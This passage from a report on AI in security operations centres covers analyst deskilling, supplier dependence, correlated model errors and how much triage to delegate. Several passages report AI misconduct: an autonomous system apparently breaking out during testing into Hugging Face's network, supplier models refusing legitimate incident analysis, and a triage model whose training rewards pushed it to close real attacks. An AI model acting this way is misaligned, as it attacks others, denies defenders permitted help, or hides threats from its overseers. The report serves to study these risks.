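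Banstola and colleagues studied a working SOC for 14 months, which may have been long enough for analysts' skills to change. They measured how much of the agent's output analysts reused and how long tickets took, but didn't test what analysts could do without the agent. They also offered it only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, so we can learn little about beginners from the study.

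### Two studies of colonoscopy

Medicine has better measurements. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. The share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

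The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors also found adenomas less often with AI switched on (25.3% of procedures) than they had before AI was introduced (28.4%). This is consistent with later patients having fewer adenomas or busier doctors searching less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they did not adjust for workload.

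Lack of practice seems an unlikely explanation, because the doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and still did nearly half of the later procedures without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, the change was more in their habits than in their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on the question and treats the result as an early signal.

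A later Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

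| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and this was the only clear change. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the group's results afterwards were about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). They apparently neither lost skill nor learned much from the AI.

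The trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill. That interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors had also gained about a year and a half of experience by then, and their patients were older and so more likely to have growths. Either change could have hidden some loss. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

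Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once people no longer expect help.

### What carries over to a SOC

In both colonoscopy and triage, people search for something they usually don't find, while a machine points out suspicious items. The Polish result is therefore a reasonable warning that analysts who switch between queues with and without a model may search less carefully in the queue without one.

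Neither study provides much evidence about the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. A doctor using AI still performs the whole examination, but an analyst whose agent closes an alert may never see it. The loss in a SOC could therefore be larger, and it could take years to appear. Both studies also took place in clinics where doctors could count what they found, but attacks are so rare that an analyst's skill could decline considerably before the decline showed in a SOC's ordinary records.

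Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, studied problem-solving with chatbots by surveying students and staff at a German campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52% to 96%. Accuracy was 95% on the easiest of four mathematical problems and fell to 81%, 67% and 48% as the problems got harder. These figures do not measure change between surveys. The study cannot show whether anyone's ability declined, because it had no control group and the set of participants changed between surveys.

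Its more relevant finding is that, on the hardest problem, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Junior analysts who can't yet solve a case alone may be similarly poor at judging whether the model has solved it.

### A junior's year before and after automatic triage

A numerical example shows the effect on newcomers. Suppose a junior analyst works 220 days a year and handles 50 alerts a day, or 11,000 a year. The SOC then introduces a model that closes nine alerts in ten. Suppose also that one alert in 500 is a real attack and that the model passes 90% of the attacks on to the junior.

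| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts seen in a year | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Real attacks among them | 22 | about 20 |
| Harmless alerts among them | 10,978 | about 1,080 |
| Share that are attacks | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Time per alert in an eight-hour day | under 10 minutes | about 95 minutes |

In some ways this is a better education. The junior meets almost as many attacks and has far longer to study each one.

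Losing the harmless alerts is the problem, because they teach an analyst what normal looks like. The junior no longer sees 90% of them, and the rest aren't typical. Suppose 300 of the original alerts came from employees logging in while travelling, and the model closes 290. The junior sees only the ten strangest and never learns what an ordinary business trip looks like in the logs. An analyst who had seen all 300 might know that travelling staff nearly always use their usual laptop, and so immediately be suspicious of the new computer in the clerk's case.

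The junior would also learn the wrong base rate. If the model failed for a week and the full queue returned, an analyst used to finding one attack in every 55 alerts would face one in every 500, with alerts arriving ten times as fast. The two attacks that the model closed by mistake might have been the most instructive of the year, since they show what the model misses.

The assumed rate of one attack in 500 alerts is high. The rate measured in one large SOC was 0.01%, or one in 10,000. At that rate, the junior analyst would see about one attack a year with or without the model, and nearly everything they learned from live alerts would be about harmless activity.

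The SOC could instead give the junior 11,000 alerts that the model forwarded from a pool of 110,000. The junior would then see almost 200 attacks a year, more than any predecessor did. But the SOC would need only a tenth as many juniors to handle the same number of original alerts. In Swimlane's survey, 37% of respondents expected higher requirements for entry-level jobs and another 10% expected fewer chances for juniors to gain experience, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

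### Can people learn faster by reviewing an agent's work?

Some vendors argue that automation will improve training. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say* (2026), Brett Candon of Dropzone AI describes "tier-1.5 analysts" who supervise and audit AI investigations from their first day. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI says juniors learn the basics much faster by taking apart completed AI investigations. After Titus's team deployed the company's models, it no longer needed to hire five permanent tier 1 staff and turned the remaining work into an internship for university students.

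Analysts probably learn very little from handling the same phishing email hundreds of times. A clear record of a good investigation gives a beginner an example that a busy senior colleague might never have had time to provide. Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2025 report by Abnormal AI in which 73% of analysts said manual or reactive work was holding back their careers.

But a junior who follows an agent through six sensible searches may agree with each of them and still not know which to try first when working alone. Bainbridge observed that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out the answer themselves. The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing this, and the inexperienced doctors' improvement did not clearly last once the AI was taken away. That AI put marks on a screen, which explain less than a written investigation does, so agents may teach better than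 it did. Candon and Titus both work for companies that sell AI, and neither reports having tested juniors without it.

Titus also wants to keep tier 1 analysts, partly so that somebody can do the work if the AI stops working. This precaution is sensible only if the analysts can do the work without the AI.

Supervising agents does involve some new skills. The analysts who used Banstola and colleagues' agent wrote standing instructions for it, which meant spelling out routines they had previously followed from habit. They could do this because they already had routines. Similarly, an analyst can notice that an agent missed a search only by knowing which searches the case needs. Checking agents is therefore largely an application of investigation skills, so a SOC can't teach it as a substitute for them.

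Employers have been slow to ask for this kind of work. D3 Security's *The SOC Rebuild Index* (2026) covers more than 1,000 American security job adverts from August 2026. Only 11.4% described work involving agents, and 67% did not mention AI.

### Keeping some cases for people

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. A SOC could do the same by giving each junior five alerts a day, drawn at random from the full queue, with the model's verdict hidden until the junior has recorded a decision. At ten minutes per alert, this would take 50 minutes a day and add 1,100 alerts a year with the normal mix of activity, which would double the number the junior in the example sees.

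The exercise can use last week's closed alerts, which avoids delaying an urgent case and lets the junior see the outcome immediately. When the junior and the model disagree, a senior analyst should decide which was right. Otherwise the exercise would teach juniors to copy the model, including its mistakes.

Random alerts would give the junior good practice in recognising normal activity but very little in recognising attacks. If one alert in 500 is an attack, the junior would see about two attacks a year this way, so the rest of the practice has to come from drills.

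### Drills without the model

Hahn, Cherry and colleagues designed a drill called Mock-SOC. They built a small company network of 15 virtual machines, attacked it in two ways and recorded the evidence. They simplified the records so that trainees could read them without any security tools. In the first attack, an intruder forged login credentials and opened files that the user had no right to see. The second was a ransomware attack.

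Trainees received a short description of the incident, a diagram of the network, and a list of employees and the files each could open. They had to ask for any further evidence, and in the first scenario a researcher asked why they wanted it before handing it over. At the end they wrote a report on what had happened and how to repair it. Asking for evidence is useful in the drill because trainees must choose the next step themselves, which an agent would otherwise do for them.

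The design assumes that analysts lose some skills without practice but keep others. After talking to staff at a commercial SOC, the researchers concluded that analysts forget a tool's features once they stop using it, but keep the ability to approach an incident, find the important data and connect the evidence. That may be too optimistic, because according to Bainbridge, reasoning about a system also fades without use. The staff they consulted were presumably still investigating incidents, so their experience is weak evidence of what happens to people who stop.

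The 25 student trainees enjoyed the sessions and thought the training would help their careers. The study shows that such a drill is practical, but not that its benefits last. The researchers observed the trainees for 20 hours in total and did not compare them with people trained another way, and only four trainees returned for the second scenario.

A drill also can't reproduce an attack that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended that simulators teach general strategies, and Mock-SOC takes the same approach. A SOC could repeat such a drill a few times a year, with experts as well as juniors, and vary the attack each time.

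### Giving people the work they need to learn

A SOC that assigns work only for efficiency will give people the tasks they already do well. If a junior has handled 60 phishing emails alone but has never traced an intruder from one machine to another, the efficient choice is to give the junior the next phishing email and leave the tracing to the agent. To train the junior, the SOC should give the agent the email and let the junior attempt the trace, with a senior analyst available to help.

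*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists characteristics to consider when delegating a task, including how critical it is, how easily someone can check the result, and whether the effects can be undone. The same characteristics help in choosing work for a learner. Tracing an intruder through the logs is a suitable exercise because it changes nothing on the network and a senior analyst can compare the learner's result with the AI agent's. Deciding whether to shut down the payment system is a poor first exercise because the decision is critical and its effects may be hard to undo.

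Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who supervise agents, to keep them attentive, and set up processes that preserve their skills. In a SOC, analysts could alternate between a week of supervising and a week of investigating by hand. This would help experts as much as juniors, and it may be enough to preserve the experts' skills.

All of these remedies take time, which is harder to justify the better the model works. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. An employer that pays for training may also soon lose the analyst to another firm. Firms are therefore tempted to hire experienced analysts trained elsewhere, which works only while enough other firms still train them. Gartner also forecasts, according to Security MEA's *Security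 Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, that a third of senior security operations posts will stay empty for more than a year, partly because juniors will have had fewer chances to gain experience.

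## What can an organisation no longer do once it depends on the model?

Even if all its analysts stay skilled, an organisation that depends on a model may become unable to measure its own errors, work without the supplier, get an independent second opinion, or say who made a decision. Of these losses, only the inability to work without the supplier has caused trouble in a documented incident. On second opinions, researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but not on security alerts. The other two losses are inferences, although practitioners have described early signs of one.

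### Losing track of the error rate

When people triage alerts, their verdicts become the organisation's record of which alerts were attacks. That record contains mistakes, but different analysts make different ones, and a colleague on another shift may disagree with a verdict and reopen the case. If a model closes most alerts and nobody re-examines them, the record for those alerts contains only the model's verdicts.

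Suppose 10 of a firm's 1,000 foreign-login alerts last year were attacks. The firm's model caught eight and closed the other two, which both came through a new cloud service. The records show eight attacks, so the model appears to have caught them all. The firm then tests two possible replacements on the same alerts, and neither flags any harmless login.

| Replacement | Attacks it really catches | Attacks caught, according to the records | False alarms, according to the records |
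|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old model's verdicts | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Catches every attack | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 2 |

The firm would probably choose the worse model. Training a new model on these records would teach it to treat such logins through the cloud service as harmless.

The same thing happens when one model grades another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake. They underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for questions the grader got wrong.

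A tool that compares each alert with past ones, as practitioners suggested to Thurner and colleagues, could also repeat its misses, even if it is never trained on them. If the model had wrongly closed the clerk's login as travel, the next login from the same foreign address would match a case marked harmless. If the model closed that one too, a third login would match two such cases.

This loop follows from how such a tool would work, but no published study seems to have traced it in a SOC. A firm would discover some misses anyway, for example when an intruder encrypts its files and demands a ransom. If it counted only attacks that reveal themselves like this, it would underestimate how often its model misses the ones that stay hidden.

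Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that reviewing an autonomous system's decisions is especially important in its first 90–180 days. A firm that stopped reviewing after that would no longer know how well the model handles new attacks. To keep track of this, a firm would need to continue checking a sample of closed alerts.

### Working without the supplier

Most teams use models that run on a supplier's computers, and access to these models has failed several times since late 2025. The table draws on Exame's *Claude fora do ar?* (2025), Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mint's *Is Claude down?* and Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*.

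| Date | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | A fault at Cloudflare, a company that many websites rely on for speed and protection, disrupted both Claude and ChatGPT | More than an hour |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order | 19 days |
| 23 June 2026 | An outage affected Claude's chat service and the API, the connection that other software uses to reach the model | Mostly over the same day |
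| 13 November 2026 | Users could not log in to Claude; later the API, Claude Security and Claude's managed agents ran poorly | 2 hours, then 2½ hours |

The June order left customers no time to prepare. It barred foreign nationals from using the two models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5.21 pm and had to disable both models abruptly. According to Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*, this was apparently the first time a leading AI company took a public model offline on the US government's instructions.

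The order probably did little harm to SOCs. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few teams could have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A similar order a year after release could do much more damage.

Short outages and long withdrawals call for different plans. Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts a day, spread evenly, and its model closes 900. At ten minutes each, the other 100 take about 17 hours, or roughly a day's work for two analysts. An outage of two and a half hours would leave about 104 alerts waiting. Reading them all would add another 17 hours of work, but the analysts could check the most serious ones and leave the rest until the model returned. This still carries some risk because, judging by CrowdStrike's figures, many intruders would reach a second machine in that time. If the model were unavailable for 19 days, the SOC would need about 21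 analysts to keep up by hand. Without them, it would have to use another model or leave most alerts unread.

A model can also be unavailable for a task while running normally. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models drove the intrusion, and Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, describes it as an accidental breakout during testing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company tried to use models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The requests included real attack commands, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Fortune, the models Hugging Face tried to use were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

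Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. Hugging Face advises others to test such a model and have it ready before an incident. Its business depends on open models, which gives it a reason to recommend them, but the advice seems sound. Cisco Talos points out that most organisations lack the expertise to make such a switch at short notice, and that even Hugging Face lost time. The ALERT-BENCH results showed that open models vary widely, so testing matters too.

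Cisco Talos recommends that teams measure how often their model refuses legitimate work. It also suggests software that detects a refusal and sends the request to a second model that the team controls. A second commercial supplier is a weaker fallback, because the Cloudflare fault disrupted two suppliers at once.

There is less guidance on working without any model. Security Arsenal, a small security company, advises teams to write down a manual procedure for each task that depends on a model and to rehearse losing the supplier. No SOC seems to have published the results of such a rehearsal. One analyst warned Thurner and colleagues that SOCs could eventually be unable to function without models.

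### When different models make the same mistake

A firm that checks its model's answers with another company's model catches fewer errors than it might expect, because different models often fail on the same questions.

Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

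Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. To express the overlap, Kohli calculates how many independent votes *k* models are worth when their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

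effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

A correlation (*ρ*) of 0 means the models' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always fail together. Here *ρ* was 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Panels of people were worth 4.0–5.8 across three sets of questions, but that comparison somewhat favours people, because their panels had ten members rather than nine and Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people gave.

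Newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

This figure can be used to estimate how good a check the second model is. If two judges each have an error rate of *e*, and the first is wrong, the probability that the second is wrong too is

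*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

With *e* at 8% and *ρ* at 0.56, the second model would miss about 60% of the first one's errors and catch only 40%. A fully independent judge of the same accuracy would catch 92%.

People's errors are not fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives 0.1–0.3 as the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors, compared with an average of 0.77 for three older models. If a person's errors had a correlation of 0.2 with the model's, someone with an 8% error rate would catch about 74% of the model's errors, but someone with a 30% error rate would catch only about 39%, no better than the second model. The person must also judge the case before seeing the model's verdict, to avoid the over-reliance seen in Bono's phishing trial.

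Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones, so a weaker but different model can add information. But just counting its vote may not help. Adding five small open models and three more leading ones to the original three lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5% on one set of questions but raised it from 68.0% to 71.3% on another.

Shared errors matter more when an attacker can choose the attack. Suppose 100 firms use models that each miss 8% of phishing emails. If the misses were independent, an email sent to all 100 firms would get past the models at about eight. If all the firms used the same model in the same way, the email would get past either all of them or none. The average would still be eight misses per email, but an attacker with access to that model could reword an email until it passed, then send it to every firm.

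None of these studies tested models on security alerts, so the claim that many SOCs would miss the same attack is an inference. Sharing a model also spreads its correct answers. In focus groups run by Pekaric and colleagues, 88% of students with a model correctly judged one message to be harmless, compared with 18% of those without. A supplier that discovers a blind spot can also correct it for all its customers at once.

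### Authority that moves without a decision

An organisation can let a model make final decisions without anyone having proposed it. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues how this might happen. People find that a model works in daily life, so they begin to trust it at work. It works there too, and one day "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They keep skipping it, and the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

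Thurner and colleagues classify this account as something the manager expected rather than had seen. The only observed part is that a few participants admitted they do not always check a model's output. The many SOCs in Crowley's survey that used AI tools without an agreed procedure would find such a change harder to notice.

Suppose the manufacturing firm requires an analyst to approve each alert before the model closes it. In January, the analysts open the evidence every time. By June they read only the model's summary, and by December they approve forty alerts at once. The rule hasn't changed, and an auditor would still find an analyst's name beside every closed alert. If someone had proposed in January letting the model close alerts alone, the firm's security chief might have refused, or agreed only for minor ones.

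Deliberate delegation is safer because someone has to say which alerts it covers and can later reverse it. It also makes responsibility clearer. One security chief asked Thurner and colleagues whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake. In the example, the blame would probably fall on the analyst who clicked "approve", even though the firm had come to depend on approvals given without anyone reading the evidence.

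### Is this different from older kinds of dependence?

An organisation may already have lost some of the abilities it would lose by depending on a model, because security teams have long depended on suppliers. They buy detection software whose workings they cannot inspect, and many pay an outside SOC to judge their alerts. A firm that outsourced its SOC years ago may have few records of its own for measuring missed attacks. These arrangements can also fail badly, as in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

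Detection software raises an alert and usually leaves the judgement to a person. If a firm uses the same model to triage alerts, investigate them and write the reports, a single fault or blind spot can affect all three steps. An engineer can compare today's detection rule with last month's, but Cisco Talos warns that a supplier can subtly alter a model's behaviour with an unannounced update. Unlike a conventional malware scanner, a model may also refuse to examine a file because it looks dangerous, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

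An outside SOC has analysts who can explain a verdict, and a contract can state what they must check. These advantages shrink as SOC providers adopt models themselves. PCQuest reports that Sophos monitors more than 60,000 customers and that its automated systems review and close over half the cases. Sophos uses several systems and sends uncertain cases to senior analysts, so the automation does not necessarily make the work poor. But a firm that keeps an outside SOC as its fallback should ask which models that SOC uses, because one outage could stop both if they rely on the same model.

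## Which decisions can a model take without a person?

A model can reasonably act alone when its mistakes would do little harm, someone is likely to notice them, and someone can undo them. Locking an ordinary employee's account often meets all three conditions. Closing an alert often doesn't, because a mistake is likely to go unnoticed, although teams have most to gain from automating this decision. People should still decide whether to accept a design risk or notify a regulator.

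### Four degrees of delegation

A team can give a model more or less freedom over any action:

- **Suggests:** the model recommends the action, and a person carries it out.
- **Acts after approval:** the model prepares the action and waits for a person to agree.
- **Acts unless stopped:** the model announces the action, waits a set time, and goes ahead if nobody objects.
- **Acts alone:** the model acts at once, and people can read about it afterwards.

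In the vendor Strike48's poll, 47% of leaders kept their agents to the first two degrees.

The two middle degrees depend on someone being there to respond. Suppose that at 3.14 on a Sunday morning a model recommends locking the clerk's account, and no analyst is on duty until Monday. If the model needs approval, the account stays open all Sunday. If it waits ten minutes for an objection, it locks the account at 3.24, almost as if it had acted alone. Whatever its policy, a team without night cover can therefore only choose at night between letting the model act alone and leaving the decision until an analyst returns.

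The degree of autonomy can also depend on the direction of the action. A team might let a model lock accounts on its own but require a person to unlock them, or let it escalate any alert but close only a few kinds.

### The case for removing people

People already make very few of the decisions in a SOC. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company whose systems recorded about 422,500 events a day. Ordinary software reduced these to 85 alerts, setting aside more than 99.9% of the events before a model or an analyst saw anything. Nelson and colleagues recommend this kind of filtering because there are usually too many events for people to read.

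The shortage of attention gets worse as a company grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated staff and traffic by ten, one detection system, limited to ten false alarms a day, went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32%. Computing power was cheap and made little difference.

Attackers' speed is another reason to automate. In the same simulation, software that acted on a model's verdicts contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. Intruders in CrowdStrike's cases took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, so human review leaves almost no margin. But the software contained only 17 attacks, while human review contained 32. Two of the software's 16 daily actions also hit harmless activity that looked like an attack. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where the evidence is strong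 and a mistake would do little damage.

Asking for approval too often can also make each approval a less effective safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. An analyst who approves 76 actions a day will probably examine each one less carefully than one who approves six.

### Does a second look at cleared emails help?

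Bono makes a more specific case for removing people, defending the default setting that hides cleared emails from analysts. Bono argues that a second look at these emails would take a lot of time and add little protection.

In the phishing trial, however, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, and they confirmed 88% of those it had correctly flagged. For an agent that catches 80% of attacks, the share that the agent and the analysts find together is therefore

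- 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70% if analysts read only the flagged emails
- 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.54 ≈ 81% if they read all of them.

The second look would catch about 11 of every 100 attacks, which is not negligible. Bono found no statistically significant difference in recall between the default setting and unaided analysts, but that comparison doesn't show whether a second look helps.

The second look takes a lot of time, though. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, this agent would clear 880, including 24 attacks. Analysts who saw its verdicts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (The paper labels this figure as seconds, but it matches the total time only if it means minutes.) Analysts reading all 880 would spend about 26 hours and catch 13 of the 24 attacks, or one every two hours. They would also wrongly flag about 120 harmless emails.

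Many firms would probably accept two hours' work to stop an attack that could reach the payment system. If the agent caught 99% of attacks, stopping each additional one would take roughly 40 hours, and Bono's argument would be much stronger. The default setting is therefore reasonable for a very good agent but hard to justify for one that catches 80% of attacks, which is about what Microsoft measured.

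A team could also have analysts read only some of the cleared emails, such as those sent to people who can approve payments. Hiding the agent's verdict from the analysts might help too, since unaided analysts caught more of the planted attacks, but they also raised more false alarms.

### A model in a simulated company

A real SOC rarely knows which of the alerts its model closed were attacks. Canale could count them, having planted every attack in the simulation. The simulated company had 200 employees and 23 services running on 166 machines, and Canale modelled it on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. It faced 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them, such as nightly backups.

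In the main test of triage, ordinary software combined weak signs of trouble about the same person or machine into alerts. A model then read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background on the people and devices. It closed the alert if it judged the activity harmless with at least 70% stated confidence. One attack can raise several alerts, so Canale counted an attack as lost only when no alert about it remained open.

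| Who decides what to close | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all alerts go to analysts) | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4, a much stronger one | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with limits on what it can close | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 31–44% of the attacks the software had detected. Analysts would have noticed the shorter queue but not the missing attacks. Under the limits in the last row, the model could close an alert only if it stated at least 90% confidence and the software's risk score was below 0.9. This saved six of the 17 attacks. Text supplied by an attacker can also sway a model's verdict.

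Canale then built a complete system that gave the model less to decide:

1. Software sends rare, severe warnings straight to analysts.
2. It combines the other signs into alerts, using known links between people, devices and programs, and gives each alert a risk score.
3. Any alert with a score of 0.9 or more goes to an analyst without the model seeing it.
4. Gemini 4 reads the rest and can close an alert only if it states at least 90% confidence.

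Canale ran this system on three simulated worlds, each covering two days. The software detected 127 of the 209 attacks, and 102 of these detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. The model lost none of the other 25, and it reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new worlds, which Canale generated after settling the design, the model lost four attacks.

### How much did the fixed rules help?

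In these results, better alerts probably did more than fixed rules to make the model safe. In one world, Canale gave alerts from two versions of the detection software to Gemini 4. Analysts still saw 37% of all attacks with the simpler alerts and 67% with the better ones, at the same number of false alarms. Across the three worlds, the limits on closing alerts kept only four of the 209 attacks from being closed.

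Duplicate alerts also helped prevent missed attacks. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of real attacks, but each of those attacks had raised at least one other alert that stayed open. A team whose software usually raises one alert per attack should expect to miss more attacks.

A perfect record on 25 attacks is not strong evidence either. A model that loses 11% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of losing none of 25, and the four losses in the fresh worlds confirm that the true loss rate was above zero.

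The system also did badly on unfamiliar attacks. Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the detection rules. The system found 113 of 128 attacks of the older types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the newer types (17%). Most of this failure arose before the model was involved, because the detection software misses far more of the newer attacks, and limits on what the model may close can't help when an attack raises no alert.

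Canale is the study's only author and also proposed the design it tested. The simulation made detection easier than usual because its logs were complete and its records of device ownership were reliable. It also contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a company of 200 people would face. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the detection systems found the test intruders only once in real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The exact percentages should therefore not be applied to a real SOC. The broader finding is more credible, since agents in ALERT-BENCH also dismissed many real attacks even though they judged most alerts correctly.

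### Can someone undo the action?

Some actions are easy to reverse but rarely reversed in practice. If a model wrongly locks a clerk's account, the clerk will complain, and an analyst can restore access in minutes. An analyst can reopen a wrongly closed alert just as quickly, but may never learn that it was wrongly closed. A team should therefore consider how it would find out about a mistake as well as how it would fix it.

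A time limit can make an automatic action safer. Nelson and colleagues advise teams to consider how long a containment measure will last when choosing one, giving the example of an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours. A model could isolate a laptop for four hours, after which an analyst must renew the isolation or end it. The team should have someone on duty when the limit expires, or an intruder may regain access to the laptop.

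### What does each error cost?

Suppose that *p* is the probability of a real attack, *F* is the cost of acting on harmless activity, and *M* is the harm that acting would prevent if the attack is real. Acting does more good than harm on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the clerk is really on holiday, locking the account on Sunday might waste ten minutes. If the login is an attack, leaving the account open until Monday might cause 40 hours of repair work. On these invented figures, locking the account is worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above about 0.4%. Isolating the payment server on a Friday might waste 50 hours of staff time if nothing is wrong and prevent 200 hours of damage if something is. The model should isolate the server only if the probability that something is wrong is above 20%.

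A threshold as low as 0.4% makes sense only if few alerts reach it. Otherwise, the model could lock out up to 240 innocent employees for each hijacked account, and the firm would soon switch it off. Attackers might also learn to trigger the locks to keep people from working.

The break-even calculation for deferring to "harmless" verdicts works in a similar way, but the costs are reversed.

### Does the model know enough about the firm?

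A model needs local information before it can act alone. When Canale removed the records linking people, devices and services, the share of attacks still flagged after Gemini 3.1 flash-lite's triage fell from 30% to 21%, and false alarms did not fall. A model that can't see the maintenance schedule might isolate a server during its nightly backup. Access to the schedule may prevent this, but much of what matters in a design decision isn't written down.

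### Is closing harder than escalating?

A model should need stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, a rule that AIDA followed. High stated confidence is a poor substitute for that evidence. Canale trained a small model that attached 90% confidence to every answer, so a rule requiring 90% confidence filtered out none of them. One version of the model missed 15 of the 25 attacks it was left to decide on.

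Training can also reward a model for closing too much. In one of Canale's experiments, the training gave the model these points for each verdict:

| | Model closes the alert | Model sends it to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless activity** | +1 | 0 |
| **Attack** | −1 | +0.5 |

If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it scores (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* points on average, and sending it on scores 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores more whenever *p* is below 40%, but few security managers would want a model to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

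Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, the share ranged from 43% to 86% across six runs. Canale suggests the points as a possible explanation but could not confirm it. Whatever the cause, the increase is a good reason to set the limits in separate software that the model can't change.

### Five decisions on the scale

The table applies these criteria to a firm like the clerk's. Nobody has tested these exact settings, so they are starting points, and a hospital or a bank might choose differently.

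| Decision | Degree of delegation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Acts alone on a few well-tested kinds; suggests on the rest | It saves the most time, but people rarely notice a wrong closure |
| Locking an account | Acts alone on ordinary accounts; acts after approval on administrators' accounts | An analyst can quickly undo it, and the employee will report a mistake |
| Isolating a server | Acts after approval | It can stop the business, and the decision depends on what the server does |
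| Accepting a design risk | Suggests | It depends on what the firm is willing to lose, and a mistake may stay hidden for years |
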